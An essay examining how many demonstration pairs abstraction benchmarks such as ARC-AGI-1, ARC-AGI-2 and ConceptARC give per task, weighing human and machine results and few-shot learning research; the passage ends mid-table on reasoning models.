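# How Many Examples an Abstraction Benchmark Should Give: Demonstration Pairs and the Few-Shot Learning Evidence

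## What a demonstration pair is and how many benchmarks supply

An abstraction benchmark tests whether a person or machine can work out an unstated rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The best known is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 small visual puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published in 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains that it is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, whereas most tests at the time measured skills a system already had. The corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition in the same format, followed in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive games. A foundation called ARC Prize runs the competitions based on these benchmarks.

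Each puzzle is a task, and its raw material is grids of coloured cells. A demonstration pair is one worked example in a task: an input grid and the output grid that the hidden rule makes from it. After the pairs comes at least one test input, a new grid for which the solver must produce the output itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature task on grids of two cells by two, with a number for each colour:

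| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test input | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Most people will see at once that the rule is to find the one coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour, so the answer is four 8s. Pair 1 alone also fits "fill the grid with 1s" and "copy the top left cell everywhere". Pair 2 rules out both, because it changes the colour and moves the cell. Pair 3 changes the colour again and leaves the cell where it was. The test input has its coloured cell in the right-hand column, where no pair has one, so a solver who gets this right has assumed that position does not matter. The rule "use the colour in the left-hand column" also fits all three pairs, but it would leave the test grid blank.

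That assumption about position is a prior. A prior is knowledge or an assumption that a solver has before it sees the examples and that makes some rules more likely than others. Chollet listed the priors that ARC relies on. He drew them from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people understand from very early in life: objects hold together and persist, agents pursue goals, small quantities can differ or match, and shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. The priors don't include language or facts about the world.

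The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and the colour of every cell. Scoring is by exact match, so one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, but the median height is 9 and the median width is 10, so a typical answer has about 90 cells. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test input, partly to allow for accidental errors and partly because he acknowledged that a task might be slightly ambiguous. The competitions now allow two, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

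### The counts

Chollet's 2019 paper reports an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task. The *ARC Prize 2025* report gives a minimum of two and a median of three. The official guide's introduction gives three to five examples per task, but its description of the data files gives two to ten pairs, "typically three". LeGris and colleagues' *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on all 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, gives a minimum of one.

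A newcomer is nevertheless likely to read that an ARC task has three to five demonstration pairs. That range appears in *The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, a web page that reprints the invitation to the first ARC competition, held on the data-science platform Kaggle. It also appears in *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025), which describes a program for generating extra pairs, and in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark. Other papers give ranges that start at two. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives "typically 2-5" for the first edition, *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also gives two to five, and *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives two to four.

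"Three to five" pairs per task is the less accurate description. If every task had at least three pairs, an average of 3.3 would mean that at most three tasks in ten had more than three, and at least seven had exactly three. "Three to five" would then mostly mean three. Some tasks also have only two pairs, including one of the two examples that Vahdati and colleagues print to illustrate the format. People probably use the phrase because it is a natural way to round an average slightly above three, and because official pages use it. But it leaves out the tasks with two pairs, which matters here because those tasks give the solver the fewest examples to learn from.

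ARC-AGI-2 kept the format, and the guide's "typically three" covers both editions. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that 767 of ARC-AGI-2's 1,000 public training tasks come from ARC-AGI-1, so averages over that set mostly reflect the older tasks. Only 6 of the 120 public evaluation tasks come from ARC-AGI-1. The number of test inputs changed more clearly between editions. ARC-AGI-1 has 419 test inputs across its 400 public evaluation tasks, or just over one per task. For ARC-AGI-2's 120 public evaluation tasks, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) counts 172 and *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts 167, both about 1.4 per task.

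Researchers outside ARC Prize have built several benchmarks related to the corpus. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents 160 new tasks, made by hand and sorted into 16 groups, each built around one concept such as sameness or counting. Every task has three test inputs. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports two to four demonstration pairs per task, while *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) reports one to four.

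Mondorf and colleagues then built a larger successor, ConceptARC-100. Each of its 1,600 tasks is a computer program that can generate any number of pairs, so the labour of drawing grids by hand no longer limits how many a task has. They raised the number of test inputs to ten but kept the demonstration pairs at three to follow ARC's format.

| Benchmark | Demonstration pairs per task | Test inputs per task | Source |
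|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 3.3 on average, median three, range two to ten | usually one, at most three | Chollet; Chollet and colleagues; ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | typically three, range two to ten | about 1.4 in the public evaluation set | ARC Prize; *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* |
| ConceptARC (2023) | two to four, or one to four | three | Mondorf and colleagues; Favole and colleagues |
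| ConceptARC-100 (2026) | three | ten | Mondorf and colleagues |

Mini-ARC and 1D-ARC are simplified versions of ARC. Mini-ARC has 150 tasks on five-by-five grids, with one test input per task. 1D-ARC, which Xu and colleagues made to suit language models, flattens the grid to a single row and has 50 variants of each of 18 rules. Mondorf and colleagues report the grid sizes and numbers of tasks for both datasets, but not the number of demonstration pairs. Researchers in this field don't often treat that number as a design choice.

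In older puzzles, the layout fixed the number of examples. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s whose format Chollet compares to ARC's, typically shows a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, which the test-taker picks from a set of options. Read row by row, the array gives two complete examples of the rule and one unfinished case. Bongard problems, named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, show six pictures on the left that share some property and six on the right that lack it, and the solver has to name the property. These twelve pictures can't be compared one for one with three ARC pairs. A Bongard picture carries only one label, its side of the page, whereas an ARC output grid specifies every cell. However, half of the Bongard pictures are counterexamples, which ARC does not supply.

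### What a solver does with the pairs

The simplest approach for a machine is in-context learning, in which a trained model does a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numerical settings learned in training). The prompt gives the pairs as text, followed by the test input, and the model writes out a grid. Xu and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. With each cell written as a colour word, GPT-4 solved at best 13 of 50 tasks they had chosen for being easy, and 81 of the 400 in the public training set. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have since done far better. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had exceeded 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

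Test-time training changes the model's weights by briefly training it on the task's own demonstration pairs before it answers. The top scorers in the ARC Prize competitions of 2024 and 2025 both worked this way. The 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, reached 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 under tight limits on computing power. Since two or three pairs are very little to train on, competitors make more by altering the originals, for example by flipping the grids or swapping the colours. Moskvichev and colleagues note that both methods had already helped the leading programs in the 2020 competition. The altered copies add training data but no evidence about the rule, and flipping can even contradict it, because a pair in which objects fall down shows them falling up when it is turned upside down.

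CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is an extreme case. Chollet and colleagues describe it in their report on the 2025 competition. It starts from random weights, without pretraining, and learns from a single task. It has 76,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

Another approach, called program synthesis, treats the pairs as a specification and looks for a computer program that meets it. Chollet thought this the best way to understand ARC. His sketch of a solver begins with a small programming language of grid operations that embody the Core Knowledge priors. The solver generates programs that turn every demonstration input into its output, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood, and runs the best three on the test input. He did not expect the simplest program that fits the pairs to generalise well. The winner of the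 2020 competition searched through combinations of 142 handmade operations and solved 21% of the hidden tasks. A more recent variant by Favole and colleagues evolves three pieces of code together: one to divide the grid into objects, one to transform them, and one to draw the result. An exact check against the pairs only separates right from wrong, so they also grade near misses, which lets the evolutionary search favour programs that are closer to correct.

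Each method therefore uses an extra pair differently. A program search can use it to rule out wrong candidates, test-time training can train on it, and a language model can take it as one more example in its prompt. There is no reason to expect the same number of pairs to suit all three.

### Two meanings of "shot"

In machine learning, a shot is one example given to a learner. Few-shot learning means learning from a handful of examples, many-shot learning from dozens to thousands, and zero-shot learning from none. On ARC these terms are ambiguous, because an "example" may be one demonstration pair or one whole solved task.

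Xu and colleagues used both senses in one experiment. Their "few-shot" prompt contained the task's own pairs, and their "in-context few-shot" prompt added two other ARC-like tasks with step-by-step solutions before those pairs. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* uses "demonstrations" only for solved tasks from the training set, each with its own rule. Scores in that paper rose as the number of solved tasks increased from zero, but even at zero the model saw every pair of the task it had to solve. EvalScope's *arc agi 2*, the documentation page of a testing tool, lists the benchmark as zero-shot but also says that each task comes with two to ten pairs. Moskvichev and colleagues likewise call their trial of GPT-4 zero-shot, meaning that nobody had fine-tuned the model on such tasks.

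Two researchers can describe the same result, on the same task and prompt, as three-shot and zero-shot. A chart of ARC scores against "number of shots" may therefore be unrelated to the number of demonstration pairs, and it is evidence about that number only if "shots" means demonstration pairs.

### Four views of the number

Defenders of the present format say about three pairs are enough, because a solver with the right priors needs no more and a solver without them lacks the ability being tested. A second group says that learning a new rule takes dozens of examples, so a solver that succeeds with three must have already known most of the rule. A third group accepts that solvers can succeed with three pairs but argues that several rules can fit so few, so a correct output does not show which rule the solver used. A fourth group would have the benchmark measure how many examples each solver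 needs instead of fixing the number.

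## The case that three pairs are enough

The case for three pairs starts with what an intelligence test should measure. In 2019 Chollet objected that AI researchers mostly measured skill, for example at chess. A program's makers can give it that skill by writing in their own knowledge of the game or by training it on as many games as they like, and either way its score doesn't show how well it would cope with something new. Skill is better evidence of general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for other things.

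Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. Without its weights and averages, his formula comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share of a task's solution that a solver could not have taken directly from its training examples. A solver scores higher if it reaches a given skill level on tasks unlike those it has seen, and lower if it had more prior knowledge or practice.

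The denominator is hard to measure. Chollet conceded that fully quantifying a solver's prior knowledge is generally impractical, so he looked for a test that didn't require it. In his view, the test's designers should list every prior it assumes and use it to compare only solvers with similar priors. They should give each solver the same human-sized amount of experience with each task, which means only a few demonstration pairs, because with thousands a slow learner could catch up with a fast one. They should also make every task unique, so that nobody can practise, and avoid tasks for which a developer could easily generate more data.

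The argument supports a small, fixed amount of experience that is fair to humans, but not three pairs specifically, since two or six would fit equally well.

### What the solver is supposed to know already

A few examples can be enough only if the solver has some idea of what to look for, so the case for three pairs depends heavily on Chollet's list of priors. The solver should see a patch of touching or same-coloured cells as an object, and still recognise it when noise or another object partly covers it. It should expect contact to matter, because in some tasks an object slides until it hits another, and in others a line rebounds from an obstacle. It should be able to count, compare, sort by size and do simple sums, with quantities below about ten. It should understand lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet also listed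 goals, because people readily see the two grids of a pair as the start and end of a purposeful process, though he thought a solver might manage without this prior.

*ARC-GEN* reproduces a puzzle that shows how much these priors help a solver. Three pink rectangles, some of them hollow, lie on a cyan grid of 15 by 15 cells. In the output, each rectangle has a green border one cell wide, and every hole is yellow. The puzzle has only two demonstration pairs, one with a single hollow rectangle and the other with two, while in the test input all three are hollow. The cells inside a hole start out the same cyan as the background, so colour alone does not explain why only the hole cells turn yellow. A solver with the idea of "inside" can explain it immediately. A solver that had only 225 separate coloured cells would have no reason to group the hole cells together, and a third or fourth pair might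 not help it much.

Defenders of the format are thinking of cases like this when they say that a solver without the priors lacks the ability being tested. More pairs might eventually raise its score, but under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the improvement would be due to the extra experience.

Michael Moffitt of Google, who wrote the ARC-GEN program but did not design the corpus, gives two reasons for the small number of pairs. He expects any competent agent to need only a handful of examples, and cites two papers as signs that this holds in practice. His secondary reason is the labour of making and checking the pairs by hand, which took several months. At 3.3 pairs per task, the 1,000 tasks required about 3,300 demonstration pairs.

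The labour explains why Chollet did not supply thirty pairs per task, but it is not evidence that three is the right number. Labour is also no longer much of a constraint. Moffitt's program can generate hundreds of extra pairs for each of the 400 public training tasks, and ConceptARC-100 still used three pairs per task even though a generator was available for every task. Such generators weaken Chollet's hope for tasks that resist mass production. They affect the hidden test tasks less, because developers cannot write a generator for a rule they have not seen.

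### How people do with so few

To check whether people could solve the tasks, Chollet had three people with high IQs work separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them. Larger studies followed. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, gave ten tasks each to people recruited online, and *H-ARC* extended the method to the whole public corpus, mostly with five tasks per person. Chollet and colleagues tested paid volunteers in a conference room while choosing tasks for ARC-AGI-2. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 tasks, called CogARC, to one group under supervision and to a larger group online.

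| Study | People | Tasks | Demonstration pairs per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 | 40 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set | two to six | 83.8% |
| *H-ARC* | 1,729 | all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | one to ten | 76.2% on the training set, 64.2% on the evaluation set |
| Chollet and colleagues | 407 | candidates for ARC-AGI-2 | not stated; same format as ARC-AGI-1 | 62% of attempts at a test input |
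| Ahn and colleagues | 40 supervised, 220 online | 75 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set | two to six | 89.5% supervised, 80.1% online |

Outside the ARC-AGI-2 trials, success means a correct grid within three attempts, with no feedback except "right" or "wrong".

The figure of 83.8% somewhat overstates people's ability, because Johnson and colleagues drew their 40 tasks from the easier public set and used only tasks with a single test input and an output no larger than 15 by 15. Still, participants looked at a new task for only 36 seconds on average before making a move, and finished it in about three minutes. Performance varied widely between tasks, and only 38.1% of those who tried the hardest one solved it.

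On the evaluation set, H-ARC's participants got fewer than half of the tasks right at the first attempt (47.8%), and about one participant in six solved none. Yet 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person, although only ten or twelve people tried each. Whether about three pairs are enough therefore depends on who has to succeed. They are nearly always enough for somebody to find the designer's answer, but for an ordinary adult recruited online, they are enough about two times in three on the harder evaluation set, counting later attempts.

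ARC Prize took the more generous reading when it built ARC-AGI-2. It kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within their first two attempts. This selection guaranteed that people can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, and the 62% success rate comes from a pool that included the rejected tasks. Chollet and colleagues later discovered that a handful of the demonstration pairs used in these trials accidentally contained wrongly coloured cells. The errors did not affect whether people could solve the tasks, because they knew to ignore the stray cells. A program search that requires an exact match with every pair would have rejected the correct rule. People evidently had such firm expectations about what a rule looks like that they could disregard part of an already tiny sample.

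Chollet predicted that practice on the training tasks would not improve people's scores, but noted that someone should test this. In CogARC, Ahn and colleagues' online participants worked through up to 75 tasks in random order over two hours. They became quicker to start drawing and very slightly less accurate. Tiredness could have masked some learning, but the result fits the idea that people start with most of what they need.

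Ahn and colleagues also found that some tasks had many common wrong answers, which they defined as identical incorrect grids submitted by at least five people on their first attempt. In one pattern-completion task, 54 people gave the correct grid, but more than 54 gave one of three particular wrong grids. The researchers attribute this to shared inductive biases, which are tendencies that let people learn fast from little evidence because they never consider most of the possible rules. A defender of three pairs can use this explanation, since it attributes people's speed to their priors. But it also means that the same priors can lead many people to the same wrong rule, which more pairs might have prevented.

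None of these studies can show whether more pairs would have helped, because everyone who attempted a task saw only the pairs its designer had supplied. A fourth pair might have helped the people who failed, and those who succeeded might have needed only two. Comparing existing tasks that have different numbers of pairs would not answer the question either, since designers may supply more pairs for rules that are harder to convey.

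### How machines do with so few

For several years, machine results did little to support this view. In May 2025, when Chollet and colleagues tested the leading models on ARC-AGI-2, none scored above 3%. A sceptic could reasonably have wondered whether the tasks gave so little information that only someone who thinks like a human would guess what the designer wanted.

That position is now hard to hold. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's score table, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 as of 17 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are within two points of it on the harder benchmark. Ten entries have 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so they may all be failing the same one or two tasks, though the table gives only totals.

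The competition scores rose almost as steeply, under tighter conditions. Entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the final ranking uses private tasks. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85% for 2026, the contest's last year. The foundation released the new results on 4 December 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

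The task format, including the small number of pairs, stayed the same as scores rose. So for nearly all the tasks, the pairs contain enough information for some solver to produce the designer's exact grid, and the low scores of 2025 were due to the solvers of the time. This is the defenders' best evidence, but it comes from solvers very unlike the ones Chollet had in mind when he made the argument.

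### Three pairs and a great deal of training

Frontier language models are trained on enormous amounts of text and code, some of it about ARC, before they attempt an ARC task. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they checked the scores of Google's Gemini 3. Their prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in ARC's own display. They concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, whether by accident or by design.

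The competition entries have also had extensive training before they see a task's three pairs. NVARC, the 2025 winner, made heavy use of synthetic puzzles in training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard in 2026. It runs several copies of a language model with 176 billion parameters, which write and test candidate programs for each task while another agent inspects and revises the answers. One of the submissions Frieder selected for ARC-AGI-2 also used weights that he had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

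One way to see how much that education contributes is to look at solvers that never had it.

| Solver | What went into it | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | a single task, with no earlier training | 20% | 4% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Tiny Recursive Model | a network of 7 million parameters, with no pretraining | 45% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |

Others have since gone further. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on the ARC puzzles themselves, with the test answers hidden, and also reached 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program,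 AlexNot, combines pattern-finders based on Core Knowledge with an evolutionary search for short programs that account for the pairs. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

These scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. CompressARC is the strictest test of the view. It solves a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which shows that a few pairs can sometimes be enough with no other training, though its designers' choices about the network count as priors too. AlexNot is the closest to the solver that Chollet sketched. It does better than CompressARC on the harder benchmark but still fails most of the tasks. The systems that score above 90% have had far more training, but they also have far more computing power and much larger networks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training.

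Defenders can reasonably reply that every solver needs priors, and that a machine may have to get from data what people learn in childhood. Chollet himself suggested that developers could use the public training tasks to familiarise an algorithm with Core Knowledge. The adults in the human studies also had more than Core Knowledge to draw on. They had decades of experience with diagrams, board games and school, and their scores are not adjusted for it. A solver that meets a new rule in a hidden task still has to infer that rule from the pairs.

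I would not call this a full answer, a defender might admit, because it rescues only half of the original argument.

 

About three pairs usually give a solver that knows what to look for enough information to identify the rule, so the claim about information holds up. The claim about measurement is harder to defend. Chollet wanted few pairs so that experience would be fixed and small, but the number of pairs fixes only a solver's experience of the task at hand. Everything it learned earlier still belongs in the denominator of his formula, and nobody has worked out how much that is for a model like GPT-6.2. A person and a model that both solve a task from three pairs get the same score, but this does not show that they learned equally efficiently.

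Chollet and colleagues accepted much of this in January 2026. They wrote that developers can now overfit even a benchmark with a private test set, if its hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on enough public material. They could not say how much this had raised scores. For ARC-AGI-3 they dropped demonstration pairs, and a solver has to discover the rules of each game by playing it.

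## Whether few-shot learning results support a handful of examples

In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt cited two papers to suggest that a handful of examples is enough in practice. One is about classifying photographs and the other about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Both have "few-shot" in the title, but neither tested whether a system could work out an unfamiliar rule from three examples.

### Five classes of image

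A neural network normally needs many labelled photographs to learn a new class of object, because each training step changes its weights only slightly. In *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, Ravi and Larochelle (2017) trained a second network, called a meta-learner, to make those changes more efficiently. The meta-learner learned good starting weights for the classifier and how to adjust them in a set number of steps.

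The meta-learner acquired this skill by practising on many small problems of the same kind. *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning* (Larochelle, 2018) shows problems with five classes, one labelled image of each class, and two more images to classify. Researchers count shots per class, so these are one-shot problems, and the five-shot version has five labelled images of each class, or 25 in all. The final test uses problems of the same form, with classes that appeared in none of the practice problems.

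*Overview of Deep Meta-Learning*, a survey chapter based on a 2021 article by Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, charts the one-shot accuracy of 17 such methods, including this one, on miniImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Most score between 45% and 65%, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. One image per class therefore raised accuracy well above chance, but even the best methods got about a third of the answers wrong.

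The classes were new at test time, but the system had already practised the same task, sorting images into five groups by what they show. The ARC equivalent would be a benchmark in which every task had the same rule, say "rotate the largest object", and only the shapes changed. Chollet made every task unique to prevent that kind of practice. The paper supports a narrower claim than Moffitt's, that after long training on a family of problems, a system can handle a new member of the family from a few examples.

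### What "few" meant for GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3's in-context learning. They used "few-shot" to mean as many examples as would fit in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. They treated a single example as a separate condition, called one-shot.

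ARC's three pairs would fall well below that range. But the range depended on how much text the model could hold, not on a theory of learning.

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, % correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

On both tests, the first example raised the score by more than all the later ones combined, and someone defending three pairs could cite this. But a TriviaQA example about a river doesn't contain the answer to a question about a film. It can show that the answer should be a short name rather than a paragraph, and perhaps what sort of quiz this is. GPT-3 already had the facts from its training, and it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples.

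Some of the other tests look more like ARC. In these, the model had to remove random symbols from a word, unscramble words, or use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. On the symbol task, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and faster in larger models. Brown and colleagues saw the same broad trends on most of their tasks. However, their standard one-shot prompt also included a plain English description of the task. ARC solvers never get a description, and solving an ARC task is mostly a matter of working out what that description would be.

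The few-shot learning paper Moffitt cites uses terms chosen to leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. His argument, however, depends on the model learning the task from scratch.

### Pointing to a task the model already knows

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn a task from the labels in a prompt's examples by replacing those labels with random ones. For instance, a prompt might contain 16 product reviews, each labeled positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. The researchers kept the reviews but chose each label at random. If a model were learning from the prompt which reviews count as positive, this should have ruined its performance.

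The experiments covered six models, each run in two ways, on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones generally lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. (One of the multiple-choice sets is called ARC, but it consists of school science questions and is unrelated to Chollet's corpus.) In three of the four reported combinations of model and task type, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement that correct examples gave, even when every label was wrong.

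Other changes to the examples hurt accuracy more. When Min and colleagues swapped the reviews for unrelated sentences, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Swapping the labels for random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that had to produce the label themselves. Without the pairing of inputs and labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. So the models had learned what makes a review positive in training, and the examples helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

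Min and colleagues found that four examples already gave a clear improvement over none, and that accuracy hardly rose after eight. They suggest that a model can pick up the format and the possible answers from very little data, and that more examples would mainly help it learn the link between input and label. If so, a handful is enough because there isn't much left to learn. An early plateau would then be weak evidence of fast learning, since a model that never learned the rule from its prompt could produce the same curve.

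They wrote that, in a strict sense of learning, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, and that the method may fail on any task whose link between input and output is not already in the model. This conclusion would be awkward for ARC if it applied there.

The results in "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" may not apply to ARC, because the tasks it tested were all classification or multiple choice, with familiar labels. The paper acknowledges that artificial tasks might depend more on correct labels, and reports that random labels lowered one model's accuracy by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. It also cites later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that reversing the labels lowered accuracy substantially. ARC answers don't come from a short list of familiar words, and the pairs are the only evidence of the rule.

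Even so, a solver could still guess some ARC rules if the outputs were shuffled among the inputs. In the guide's miniature task, one coloured cell fills the whole grid with its colour. Shuffling the three outputs would mean the colours no longer matched, but each input would still have one coloured cell and each output would still be a single colour, so the rule would be the obvious guess. Most ARC rules are harder to guess. For example, familiarity with grids would not tell a solver whether a given task sorts objects by size or by colour.

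### When memory can't supply the answer

More recent experiments use problems that recognition alone cannot solve. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by one character to identify. In one version, they randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so a network could answer correctly only by using the labels in that sequence. All four networks they compared came close to 100% accuracy.

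In another version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the networks could either read the label from the sequence or memorise it. Their ability to read it from the sequence rose early, then gradually declined as they memorised more. Networks of this type can evidently do both, but they may stop learning from examples when they can rely on memory instead. However, they used the examples only to learn which of two labels went with which character, and they had trained for up to a million steps on problems of exactly that form.

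Larger models that answer questions about images, called vision-language models, may well say that two legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock, because peacocks normally have two. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such pictures, covering leg counts, colours, shapes, directions and positions. They compared the altered pictures with ordinary ones in which the expected answer was correct.

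With 16 examples, the largest model tested, which has 235 billion parameters, improved by 27.2 points on the altered pictures and by 2.9 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, they should have helped about equally on both, so they changed how the model answered, not just the format of its answers. In the smaller models, the improvement was weaker and less concentrated on the altered pictures, and shuffling the labels made little difference, much as Min and colleagues had found.

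What the large model switched to was something it could already do, namely counting the legs it saw. Where the underlying visual skill was weak, examples did little. Wang and colleagues express the idea in a formula, which in simplified form is:

P(answer | examples) = Σₛ P(answer | s) × P(s | examples)

Here *s* is one way of answering, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting the legs in the picture. Each way makes some answers more likely than others, and the examples determine how much weight each way gets. On this view, examples shift weight between the terms of the sum but don't add new terms.

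This version of the recognition reading is better than the one from 2022 because it doesn't require models to ignore the labels, which larger models clearly don't always do. It also applies naturally to ARC, with *s* as a candidate rule. The pairs matter because they pick out one rule among many, but the solver must already have that rule or be able to assemble it from parts it has.

### Solved tasks with different rules

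Extra examples can also help when they contain no information about the rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) examined this mainly through an artificial puzzle. Sixteen fruit names are arranged in a four-by-four square that the model never sees. The model gets a long list of fruits made by wandering from neighbour to neighbour in the square, then six pairs in which the second fruit lies two steps to the right of the first. It must then complete a seventh pair.

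A "shot" in this experiment is a whole solved puzzle with the fruits arranged differently, so it doesn't reveal where the fruits are in the new puzzle. Accuracy still rose as the researchers added up to 32 solved puzzles, even when those puzzles used differently shaped layouts.

To see why, they measured how well they could reconstruct the hidden layout from the model's internal activity. They could do so about equally well with or without solved puzzles. However, erasing that information generally harmed the model's answers more when it had been given solved puzzles first. The model apparently worked out the layout in both cases, and the solved puzzles led it to use that information more.

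Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the answers in the solved puzzles with random fruits, whereas random labels had done little harm in the 2022 experiments. Much of the improvement came from a shortcut. The six pairs and the question already use 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that learns never to repeat one has only three left to choose from. Scrambling the list of fruits, which destroys the evidence about the layout, barely hurt three of the smaller models. It clearly hurt the larger commercial ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, which exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 intact puzzles, so elimination can't explain all of their improvement.

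The paper's ARC experiment followed the same plan, and solved tasks with other rules raised scores on both editions of the benchmark. The evidence about the new rule stayed the same throughout, so a shortage of pairs cannot be the only reason scores were low without solved tasks.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because the researchers counted correct cells instead of solved tasks. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they solved too few tasks for exact scoring to be useful. Copying the input grid would get 51.44% of the cells right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.24% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better sense of what ARC outputs usually look like, which is still prior knowledge supplied in the prompt, and not from a better grasp of the rule.

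### One worked example for reasoning models

For reasoning models, adding examples can become counterproductive quite early. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested seven of them on six sets of mathematics problems in March 2025. They report that one worked example gave the best results on every dataset and with every model they tried. Their main comparison, however, was between no examples and five. These are the results for the DeepSeek models on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems:

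| Model | No examples | Told to think step by step | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| R1-7B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| R1-8B | 36.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| R1-14B | 6.7% | 13.3% | 33.0% |
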